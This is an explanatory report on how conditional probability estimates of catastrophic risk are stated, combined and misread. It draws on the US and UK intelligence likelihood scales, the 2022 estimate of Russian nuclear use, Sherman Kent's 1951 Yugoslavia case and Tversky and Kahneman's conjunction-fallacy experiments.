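# Conditional Probability Estimates of Catastrophic Risk and How Decision-Makers Receive Them

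## What a conditional estimate says, and the official scales for stating it

In 2022, US intelligence agencies reportedly put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50% if Russia's lines in Ukraine collapsed. This estimate was conditional on the collapse, so it did not mean that the overall chance of nuclear use that year was about 50%.

A *conditional estimate* gives the probability of an event assuming that a stated scenario, the *condition*, occurs. Analysts write it P(event | scenario) and read the bar as "given". An *overall estimate*, P(event), assumes no scenario. It averages over all the ways things may go, including those in which the condition never occurs. Analysts often use conditional estimates for catastrophes with few or no precedents. These estimates appear in briefings to heads of government, in studies of nuclear war and terrorism, and in recent attempts to estimate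 how much harm people could do with the help of AI.

### From the conditional figure to the overall one

The law of total probability connects the two. For a scenario that either occurs or does not:

P(event) = P(event | scenario) × P(scenario) + P(event | no scenario) × P(no scenario)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear use is 50% if the front collapses and 1% if it holds, and that the chance of a collapse is 10%. The overall estimate is then 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.05 + 0.009 = 0.059, or 5.9%. It would be about 1.5% if the chance of a collapse were 1%, and 25.5% if that chance were 50%, while the conditional estimate would stay at 50%. Someone who hears only the conditional estimate can't work out the overall risk, because that also requires the chance of a collapse and the chance of nuclear use if the front holds.

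The order of the terms also matters. In the same example, 5 of the 5.9 percentage points come from cases in which the front collapses, so if a nuclear weapon does go off, the chance that a collapse preceded it is about 85%. That figure is P(scenario | event), which is easy to confuse in loose speech with the 50% we started with, P(event | scenario).

Longer scenarios need a chain of such estimates. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies committee report advising the US government, describes how to compute a scenario's probability as a series of conditional probabilities, each taking the earlier steps as given. Here the chance of a collapse followed by nuclear use is 10% × 50% = 5%. If the chance of retaliation after both is 40% (another invented figure), the probability of the whole sequence is 2%. An analyst who treated collapse and nuclear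 use as unrelated and multiplied their overall probabilities, 10% × 5.9%, would get about 0.6% for the first two steps, less than an eighth of the correct figure, because collapse makes nuclear use far more likely.

The estimate also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the condition. "The front collapses" covers both an orderly retreat and the encirclement of an army. Suppose 70% of collapses would be retreats, with a 35% chance of nuclear use, and 30% would be encirclements, with an 85% chance. The estimate for "collapse" is then 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 50%, which fits neither case. A leader who can already see an encirclement forming should not rely on that figure. But a condition can also be too narrow. The National Academies committee warns that each added detail makes a scenario less likely, until its probability is very small, and advises analysts to keep only the components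 that matter to the decision.

### What a decision-maker usually wants to know

A conditional estimate gives only the probability of an event if a scenario occurs. People who receive one tend to confuse it with the probability of the scenario itself, or with how much their own action would change the risk. A leader deciding whether to send weapons, impose a blockade or make a concession mostly needs to know how much that action would change the risk.

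Suppose a government is considering an arms shipment that would raise the chance of collapse from 10% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the overall risk of nuclear use rises from 5.9% to 10.8%. That increase of 4.9 percentage points is the added risk to weigh against the benefits of the weapons. The 50% is not the overall risk under either choice.

But "if nothing else changes" is a large assumption. An observed collapse is also evidence about whatever caused it, so the probability that fits it can be wrong for a collapse one brings about. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the enemy government is either in a political crisis or secure, and outsiders cannot tell which.

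| State of the government | Probability of that state | Chance of collapse if outsiders do nothing | Chance of nuclear use after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Secure | 80% | 5% | 20% |

If no one intervenes, the probability that the front collapses is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10%, as before. Six of those ten percentage points come from cases in which the government is in crisis, so an analyst who sees the front collapse should raise the estimated chance of a crisis from 20% to 60%. The chance of nuclear use given an observed collapse is therefore 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 50%.

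If an outside power instead forces the collapse, with an offensive strong enough to break the front whatever the state of the government, the collapse is not evidence of a crisis. The probability of a crisis stays at 20%, and the chance of nuclear use is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 30%. Statisticians who study causation write P(event | do(scenario)) for the probability of an event given a scenario that someone brings about. The earlier number is also correct, but it applies to a collapse that is observed rather than forced.

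The figure for a forced collapse could also exceed 50%, because a government that blames foreign attackers for its defeat might be readier to use nuclear weapons. The example assumes that a government would react to a forced collapse just as it would to any other. The National Academies committee similarly asks analysts to condition the probability of an event on earlier decisions by the United States and its adversaries, giving the example that reducing American vulnerabilities can change what an adversary does. So a conditional estimate meant to guide action has to account for how the condition would come about.

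### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Intelligence agencies attach two labels to a judgement. *Likelihood* is how probable the analyst thinks the event is. *Analytic confidence* is how well supported the analyst thinks that likelihood is, and agencies usually rate it low, moderate or high. A 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads deserves high confidence, but a 50% estimate that a leader will make a particular decision may deserve very little if there is little reporting on that leader. One new source could change the leader estimate substantially.

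The main American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two. It does not define what separates high confidence from moderate or low.

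Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government school for intelligence officers, described the effects of that gap in a 2019 paper that ODNI released five years later. Most agencies had agreed on three levels, but not on the criteria for them. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The researchers also noted an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate".

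They also used two imaginary countries to show that the labels, though distinct, constrain each other. In their view, an analyst could plausibly write "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then state moderate confidence, but calling the invasion "almost certain" and then stating low confidence would be nonsense. An analyst with poor evidence should not have put the likelihood near 95% in the first place, because weak evidence should leave the estimate close to what it would have been without that evidence.

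British practice is more definite about where a rating comes from. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for government analysts in the UK, describes its Analytical Confidence Ratings in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Analysts choose high, moderate or low with the help of an evaluation tool that covers three categories:

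- the information base, meaning the sources behind the assessment;
- analytical rigour, meaning how the analysts examined that information;
- complexity and volatility, meaning how the subject itself affects the assessment, for instance because events are moving fast.

The rating comes with a short statement of the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how analysts could raise their confidence.

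The category of complexity and volatility is the difficult one for conditional estimates, because all the evidence predates the condition. Reports on what a leader intends today are only indirect evidence of what he would do after a military disaster, which would change his options and perhaps his advisers. An analyst may have good grounds for saying how likely a collapse is but poor grounds for saying what would follow it, and a single confidence rating for the whole assessment would hide that difference.

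### The two scales

The US and UK governments both tie words to ranges of percentages. ODNI requires US analysts to use one of two sets of seven terms and strongly discourages them from mixing the sets. PHIA's Probability Yardstick also has seven bands. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023). All British intelligence professionals who do all-source assessment now use the Yardstick, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*.

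| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
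| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so a judgement of exactly 20% could take either of two labels. The British bands have gaps between them because, according to Defence Intelligence, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. PHIA similarly prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data.

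The differences matter for this kind of estimate. On the US scale, 50% is a "roughly even chance", but the British scale has no term for it, so a British analyst must round down to "realistic possibility" or up to "likely". The invented overall estimate of 5.9% is "very unlikely" on the US scale and falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" on the British one. The US scale has no term for anything below 1%.

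It is uncertain how often US analysts use the official terms as intended. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the ICD 203 framework, and proposes replacing its seven bands with four. The figure rests on one person's memory. The bands are between 4 and 25 percentage points wide, so the article is not quite right when it complains that the scale makes analysts judge in steps of five points.

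### Assumptions, and the missing rule for conditions

Neither government's standards include a rule for stating a conditional estimate. The closest provisions in both countries are requirements about assumptions.

ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that analysts use to frame or support an argument. Under its directive, analysts should state assumptions explicitly when they are the "linchpin" of an argument or bridge an important gap in the information. Analysts should also explain how the judgement would change if an assumption proved wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgement if detected. Under a separate standard, they should assess plausible alternatives, especially where an unlikely event could have a large impact.

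The British rule on assumptions is slightly less strict than the American one. In its *Common Analytical Standards*, PHIA (2025) tells analysts to separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely exclusively on assumptions. It says they "may" state explicitly which assumption a judgement depends on, whereas American analysts "should". British analysts should "understand" what happens if that assumption fails, while American analysts should explain it to the reader. The British text is stricter on another point, because PHIA wants every judgement to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

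An assumption differs from a condition in that the analyst treats it as true. An analyst who writes "if the front holds" is stating a condition and makes no claim about whether the front will hold. In the first set of invented figures, an analyst who assumes that the front will hold, without saying so, will report a 1% chance of nuclear use, and a reader will take this for the overall estimate. It is really P(event | no collapse), and the overall estimate is almost six times as high. An analyst who followed ODNI's rule would state the assumption and explain that the risk is far greater if it fails, which would alert the reader to both conditional estimates. The rule does not require the analyst to say how likely the assumption is to fail, and without that number the reader cannot combine the two estimates.

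The UK guidance contains one conditional sentence, "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which PHIA cites as bad practice because it implies a judgement without making clear what the judgement is. The complaint is evidently about "might", which is not a term on the yardstick. Replacing it with "is likely to" would satisfy the guidance but leave open how exactly to define X, how likely X is, and whether it matters who brings X about.

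### Whether the standards have changed

The scale in ICD 203 dates from January 2015, when the directive replaced a 2007 version. Two later technical amendments concern annual training for analysts and the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about politicised or biased analysis. Neither changes the scale or the rules on assumptions. *IC Analytic Standards*, the US intelligence community's own account, says that the Director of National Intelligence revised and approved the standards again in June 2023, which may refer to an amendment. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the January 2015 directive and no successor.

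The official scales may still change. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, carried a notice that all intelligence community policies were under review for compliance with executive direction. In the UK, PHIA published its guidance on 24 March 2025 and had recorded no later update by June 2026.

### A vague warning, rewritten

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that forecasting methods, such as structured question design, can complement the US directives without replacing them. Designing a question well mostly means deciding in advance what would count as the event, and doing this also improves warnings. This warning about the two imaginary countries is incomplete: "If its front collapses, Sylvania might resort to nuclear weapons." A complete version, with every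 detail invented, could read as follows.

> If Sylvania's army retreats more than 50 kilometres along at least half of its eastern front before 31 December, there is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that Sylvania will detonate at least one nuclear weapon on or above Freedonian territory by 31 January. Analysts have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on Sylvania's published doctrine and two reports of talks among senior officers, with no reporting on the leader's own intentions and no precedent. The estimate applies if Freedonia's army forces the retreat with the foreign aid it now receives, but not if foreign troops join the offensive. A retreat on this scale before 31 December is very unlikely (5–20%). Without one, there is almost no chance (1–5%) of a nuclear detonation by 31 January.

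The condition now has a threshold, so two readers watching the same map would agree on whether it had occurred. The event has one too, which excludes a nuclear test on Sylvania's own soil. The estimate sets separate dates for the condition and the event because a collapse in the last days of December would otherwise leave no time for the event. It states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as ODNI requires, and the basis shows that new reporting on the leader would shift the estimate most. The paragraph on foreign troops distinguishes a collapse that comes about in the expected way from one that outsiders force.

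The last paragraph supplies the two numbers missing from the original warning, so a reader can roughly work out the overall risk. Taking the lowest value in every band gives 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or 3.2%. Taking the highest gives 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 15%. An analyst who had 50%, 10% and 1% in mind, which give an overall risk of 5.9%, would lose that precision by reporting only the bands. Whether the precision was justified depends on how good the 50% estimate was.

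## Cases on record: estimates given to leaders in crises

### Ukraine, autumn 2022

Two American journalists made the 50% estimate of 2022 public, but they attach different conditions to it. David Sanger's *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (2024) draws on 18 months of interviews for the New York Times with officials, diplomats and military officers. Bob Woodward reported the estimate in his book *War*, which ABC News summarised in *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* shortly before the book's publication in October 2024.

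| | Sanger | Woodward |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the estimate | The CIA | "US intelligence" |
| Condition | Ukrainian forces destroy Russian defensive lines and look as if they might try to retake Crimea | Ukrainian forces surround 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson |
| Event | Nuclear use | Putin uses tactical nuclear weapons |
| Probability | Might rise to 50% or higher | 50% |
| When | About October 2022 | Late September 2022 |

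The two conditions overlap, but either could occur without the other. Ukraine could have trapped the troops at Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnieper River, while Crimea was still out of reach. It could also have broken through further east and threatened Crimea without surrounding anyone. Russia would have been trying to save an army in the first case and keep a peninsula in the second. These may be two estimates, or one that officials remembered differently.

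Both versions also define the event loosely. According to Sanger, nobody in Washington knew what kind of nuclear strike Putin might have in mind. It could have been a detonation over the Black Sea or an attack on a Ukrainian base. Neither version gives a date by which the strike would have to happen.

US agencies had intercepted frequent conversations about nuclear weapons within the Russian military. In one of them, a very senior commander discussed the logistics of detonating a weapon on the battlefield. But Biden's briefers told him they had no evidence that Russia was moving any nuclear weapons. Sanger adds that no one knew how to assess the accuracy of the 50% estimate, because a decision to use nuclear weapons depends so heavily on emotion and accident.

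In the ABC News summary of Woodward, the assessed chance of Russian nuclear use rose from 5% to 10% and then to 50%. It is unclear whether the first two figures, like the 50%, assumed an encirclement. If they were overall estimates, the three numbers do not track the same probability over time. An overall 10% and a conditional 50% could both have been correct on the same day, as long as the chance of an encirclement was no more than 20%, because half of that chance would count toward the overall risk.

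Some evidence supports this reading. On 1 October, within days of Woodward's date for the assessment, the New York Times reported that senior American officials thought the chances of nuclear use "remain low" (quoted in Political Wire, *Putin's Nuclear Threats Stir Growing Alarm*, 2022). The officials may also have wanted to calm the public.

### What Washington did

By Woodward's account, Biden told Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, to tell the Russians how the United States would respond. Sullivan, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin all called their counterparts. Austin spoke to Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, on 21 October, and a US official confirmed to reporters that the purpose was to warn against nuclear use. Woodward writes that Austin told Shoigu that Washington would reconsider its limits on weapons for Ukraine. In mid-November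 the CIA director, William Burns, met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, to deliver the same warning. Burns told Sanger that Naryshkin "swore" Putin did not intend to use a nuclear weapon.

These warnings were an attempt to lower the conditional probability. A Russian leadership that expected a heavy American response would be less likely to use a nuclear weapon, even if one of its armies were surrounded. The 50% estimate that Sullivan read in September may therefore have been out of date by November. Neither journalist reports what American response the analysts had assumed in making it.

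The other way to reduce the risk was to make the condition less likely by limiting what Ukraine could do. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described to Sanger a "nuclear paradox" in which the better the Ukrainians did, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a bomb or reach for one.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, links the same fear to America's reluctance to supply long-range weapons. It quotes Blinken's remark in early 2025 that nothing is more serious "even if the possibility went from 5 to 15 per cent". The figures describe a change in risk, but because Blinken introduced them with "even if", they read as an illustration rather than an agency's estimate.

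The Kherson condition never occurred, so nobody can check the 50% estimate against what happened. Most conditional estimates of catastrophe have this problem. Russia announced its withdrawal from the west bank on 9 November, according to the anonymous newsletter The National Security Desk (2026) in *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*. The troops crossed the river before Ukraine could surround them, so an encirclement was no longer possible when Burns met Naryshkin a few days later.

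In September 2024, Burns said publicly that there had been "a genuine risk" of the use of tactical nuclear weapons in the fall of 2022, according to NBC Bay Area. He gave no number or condition in those remarks, and added that his agency had never thought the West should be "unnecessarily intimidated".

### What remains contested

Scholars have only begun to study the crisis. *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn 2026) sets out what is established and what is disputed. Kühn's earlier article, *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025), attributes the heightened assessment only to "parts of the US administration". It concludes that, without verifiable evidence, every major theory of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons can explain Russia's restraint to some degree. Deterrence or a moral taboo may have held Putin back, or he may never have come close to giving the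 order.

The meaning of the intercepts is also uncertain. The National Security Desk reports that American officials disagreed over whether the Russian officers had real intent or were doing routine contingency work. George Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, takes the episode seriously, although he thinks that most of the 135 Russian "nuclear threats" counted by Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, did not deserve to be taken seriously. In his view, public and secret evidence from late September to early October 2022 indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for a possible detonation. This supports the alarm in Washington but not any particular probability, since an army that prepares a nuclear option might have a 5% or a 50% chance of using it.

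### How the condition disappeared

Biden's own public warning was conditional. At a fundraiser on 6 October 2022, he spoke of a direct threat of nuclear use in the war "if in fact things continue down the path they've been going", as Sanger quotes him. He also addressed the chance of all-out war if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, saying he did not think anyone could easily use one "and not end up with Armageddon".

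Fortune (2022) reported Biden as saying that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was at its highest since 1962, a claim about the overall risk. He had invited that reading by comparing the moment to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The next day, according to AP's *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022), administration officials said he had wanted to convey the danger if Russia deployed tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

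The 50% estimate changed in similar ways. The Jakarta Post (2024) kept the condition from Sanger's article but changed Ukrainian forces that looked as if they "might try" to retake Crimea to forces "on the brink" of retaking it, and "50 percent or even higher" to "above 50 percent". A news story on Woodward's book carried the headline *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%*, with no mention of an encirclement. The entry in Nonpro Archive's *50% Chance Russia Would Use Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* has no condition, although it cites the Associated Press, whose story on the book had included one. Harvard's Belfer Center also omits the condition in its summary of Kühn's 2026 article, giving the likelihood of Russian nuclear use as "fifty percent or higher".

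A headline is likely to leave out the condition about 30,000 troops on a riverbank. A reader who sees only the short version will think that the United States considered nuclear use about as likely as not.

US analysts also wrote a kind of conditional assessment that is much harder to misreport. In late 2022 they examined how the world economy would respond if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. They judged that the dollar would almost certainly rise, food prices would probably increase immediately afterward, and growth would probably slow, with many countries falling into recession. They thought it "even possible" that banks in many countries could become unstable. They also listed developments that could worsen the damage, such as export bans by food producers.

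Officials can use an assessment like this to prepare for the nuclear strike without anyone estimating how likely it is. Few readers would forget that the forecast is conditional, because panic buying and lost grain shipments make little sense without the strike that causes them. The analysts also had precedents for the effects on prices, but none comparable for Putin's decision. Oil prices had risen by more than 25% in the first two weeks of the war, and wheat prices had risen by 5.5% when Russia briefly suspended a grain export deal in October.

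### A "serious possibility" in 1951

Long before these leaks, American officials had trouble agreeing on what a warning meant even when they had the full text. In March 1951 the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 29-51, giving their joint judgement of how likely the Soviet Union or its East European allies were to invade Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Stalin, before the end of the year. They concluded that an attack was "a serious possibility".

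Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes what followed. Kent was on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the estimate. A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

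Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest in between. One member therefore thought an attack four times as likely as another did. Kent mentions no decision that depended on the estimate. The invasion never came, which was consistent with all of these odds.

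The analysts had been more definite about what an attack would look like. In draft conclusions of 2 March for CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), they wrote that "if the Kremlin decides" to attack, it would openly use only its allies' forces, with unofficial Soviet help. They thought it would probably send its own troops only if fully prepared for general war. They had no reliable evidence on whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, and in this draft they called an attack "a real possibility".

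The draft was fairly precise about what form an attack would take if a decision were made to launch one, but vague about how likely that decision was. The reports from 2022 also give a clear figure for what would follow if the condition were met, but no figure for how likely the condition was to be met.

The agencies revisited the question on 4 May, more than a month after Kent's conversation with the chairman. According to CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), there was still no new evidence of a Kremlin decision, but military preparations in the neighbouring states were continuing. The analysts thought these preparations gave "added emphasis" to the conclusion that an attack was a serious possibility. The distribution list included the Office of the President, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These readers could learn that the danger had grown somewhat,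 but the analysts had never agreed on how high it was before.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to solve the problem with a table. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, found the distinctions too fine for the evidence, and settled on five levels centred on 93%, 75%, 50%, 30% and 7%. They reserved the word "possible", without an adjective, for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate. In 2022, an analyst who followed this rule and thought Putin's reaction to an encirclement was impossible to predict would have called nuclear use "possible" and given no percentage. Under current American rules, the same analyst could give a likelihood and state low confidence in it.

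Kent also urged readers to consider the chance that a reassuring judgement was wrong. He wrote that if analysts were "almost certain" that Fidel Castro would not try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still perhaps a 5% chance that Castro would. Leaders ask about a possible catastrophe because of that small remaining chance.

Many of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table or ignored it. The more serious opponents, whom he called "poets", thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that a careful writer cannot stop a careless reader from taking away only a general impression. Kent conceded this and said he deplored it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though the official scales now in use descend from it.

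### Percentages in the 1970s

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, later tried printing numerical probabilities. In *If the Weatherman Can*, James Marchio (2014) traces the experiment to complaints about phrases such as "it is believed" from senior defence officials, especially Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

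In a trial that began in January 1976, DIA analysts gave each judgement in selected reports a percentage likelihood and a letter for their confidence in the source material, from A for high to C for low. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of one of the products, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and thought they made DIA's judgements more credible, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. In July, DIA extended the percentages to all major judgements in that product and dropped the letters.

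The practice continued at least until August 1977 and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio has found no document that shows conclusively why it stopped, but he thinks one of the main reasons was that its sponsors left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and the White House committee that had pressed for clearer statements of uncertainty had already closed.

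Demand was also weaker than the survey had suggested. In April 1977 the Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre, published a study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence. Few seemed bothered by words such as "probably", and none cited the numerical experiments as a model. The makeup of the survey's respondents can explain the difference. Only 17% of the readers DIA surveyed had replied, and those who cared about percentages were probably more likely to do so. DIA's readers also worked in defence, where Marchio finds more support for numbers than elsewhere in government.

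Several analysts who took part in the experiment had doubts too, and warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, recalled that the numbers did not always work well, partly because analysts had too little training and nobody consistently tracked how accurate their judgements were. Wilson's comparison with the weather fails on this point, because a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust.

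At least four National Intelligence Estimates between 1992 and 1994, including ones on Croatia, Iraq and Russia, still expressed key judgements as odds or percentages. A numerical estimate like the 50% given in 2022 was therefore unusual but had precedents.

### Two presidents and their odds

The best-known probability estimate from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is President John F. Kennedy's own. According to Theodore Sorensen, his adviser and speechwriter, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade of Cuba over an air strike on the Soviet missiles there. It is unclear from the remark, as usually quoted, whether he meant the odds before or after that choice. If he meant the odds before it, the blockade might have been a way of reducing them, but if he meant the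 odds after it, he had accepted an enormous risk.

His advisers' arguments are easier to interpret. Kwong and colleagues quote a history of the crisis by James Blight and David Welch, who divide the advisers into hawks and doves. The hawks wanted whichever action was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear catastrophe, even if the action was less effective. Both groups compared probabilities conditional on what the United States did, but they focused on different events, so better estimates alone might not have led them to agree.

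In the spring of 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound it had found in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely this was, and their estimates ranged from 30 or 40% up to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at about 60% and told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. Obama decided that the odds were about 50–50 and ordered the raid, in which American commandos found and killed bin Laden. He later complained to the journalist Mark Bowden that the probabilities he received had "disguised uncertainty".

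The question was simpler than the ones about Yugoslavia or Ukraine because it concerned a present fact and did not depend on a future scenario. The advisers were judging largely the same evidence but still disagreed widely, in part because they had different experience. Morell, for example, was thinking of Iraq, where the agencies had been badly wrong.

Obama's "50–50" is ambiguous. He may have meant it as an estimate of likelihood, which would be on the low side because most of the range he had heard lay above 50%. He may instead have been expressing low confidence because he did not know whom to believe. The decision to send the commandos also depended on the raid's chance of success if bin Laden was in the compound and on the consequences if he was not. If Obama would have approved the raid at 40% as readily as at 80%, the argument over the exact figure did not affect his decision.

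### Memory, leaks and selection

These accounts rest on what participants remembered and were willing to tell. Kent published his 13 years after the conversation it describes. Kennedy gave his odds afterward, recalling how the danger had seemed. Sanger and Woodward wrote much sooner after the events, but about assessments that were still secret. In the ABC News story, an anonymous US official confirmed that there had been intelligence about a possible nuclear strike and that leaders across the government had been told to call their counterparts. The story does not quote the official confirming the 50% estimate, and the White House declined to comment on individual anecdotes.

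Two well-connected reporters arrived at roughly the same number, which is some evidence that the estimate existed, although they may have spoken to the same people. They also reported different conditions for the number, which is another reason for caution. Perhaps the agencies produced two estimates, but it is equally plausible that officials, two years later, remembered "50%" vividly and the condition attached to it only roughly.

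Officials who managed a crisis have a motive to stress afterward how dangerous it was, but during the crisis they may have reason to understate the danger. Perkovich notes that NATO leaders had reason to play down Russian threats so that European voters would keep supporting Ukraine. A leaked estimate could therefore be slanted in either direction, depending on who leaked it and when.

Even an accurate report of the number would not show that it changed a decision. In 2022 the White House had both the estimate and the intercepts, which were alarming on their own. One official told Sanger that the 50% estimate "got everyone's attention fast", but nobody has said whether Biden would have sent different warnings after hearing 20%.

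The recorded cases are a biased sample. Books will cover a president who hears "50%" and spends weeks trying to prevent a nuclear strike, but probably not one who hears "5%" about a crisis that subsides, or one who hears "50%", does nothing and sees no strike. Kent discovered the confusion over Yugoslavia only because a reader happened to ask what two words meant. The Yugoslavia estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and he wondered how many of the others had the same problem.

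## Experiments on how people form and read probability estimates

Experimenters can test how much a number matters to a decision by randomly giving similar people different versions of an estimate and comparing what they do with it. Case records cannot show this. Many participants have been students or online volunteers, but some experiments used professional forecasters, intelligence analysts or military officers.

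### How detail makes a scenario seem more likely

The National Academies committee warned that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely. A scenario cannot be more probable than any one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and report that people easily violate it.

In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken, very bright and deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The longer statement sounds more like Linda because it adds feminism, which fits her description better than working as a bank teller does.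 Training in statistics reduced the error, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated the longer statement as more likely.

Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake about world politics. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The average answers (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high ones) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters thus gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one. In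 a similar test, 245 undergraduates put the chance of a deadly North American flood at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Analysts also usually estimate only the scenario in front of them and have no reason to estimate the broader event that includes it.

The results do not show which group's estimates were less accurate. The mention of Poland may have made a remote event seem too likely, or the forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations may have answered too low because they did not think of Poland. A vivid scenario can therefore correct an oversight as well as inflate an estimate, and an analyst whose estimate rises while writing one cannot easily tell which is happening.

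Tversky and Kahneman think people are particularly prone to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone when one is a possible cause of the other. People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and the higher conditional figure then raises their answer. Some evidence for this comes from a study that asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot exceed the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. Those students' average for the second figure was 45%. A separate group estimated the conditional figure, the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, at 59% on average. The conditional figure may well have influenced the students who erred, but they had not simply answered the conditional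 question by mistake, since their average was lower.

The same habit would cause a much larger error in the invented example of the collapsing front, where the chance of nuclear use after a collapse was 50% but the chance of a collapse followed by nuclear use was 5%. Someone whose estimate of the joint probability moved even a third of the way from 5% to 50% would put it at 20%.

In the health survey, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when the question concerned 100 men and asked for numbers of men instead of percentages. It fell to 11% when the students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that questions about frequencies make many such biases disappear. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers the dispute over this claim in detail.

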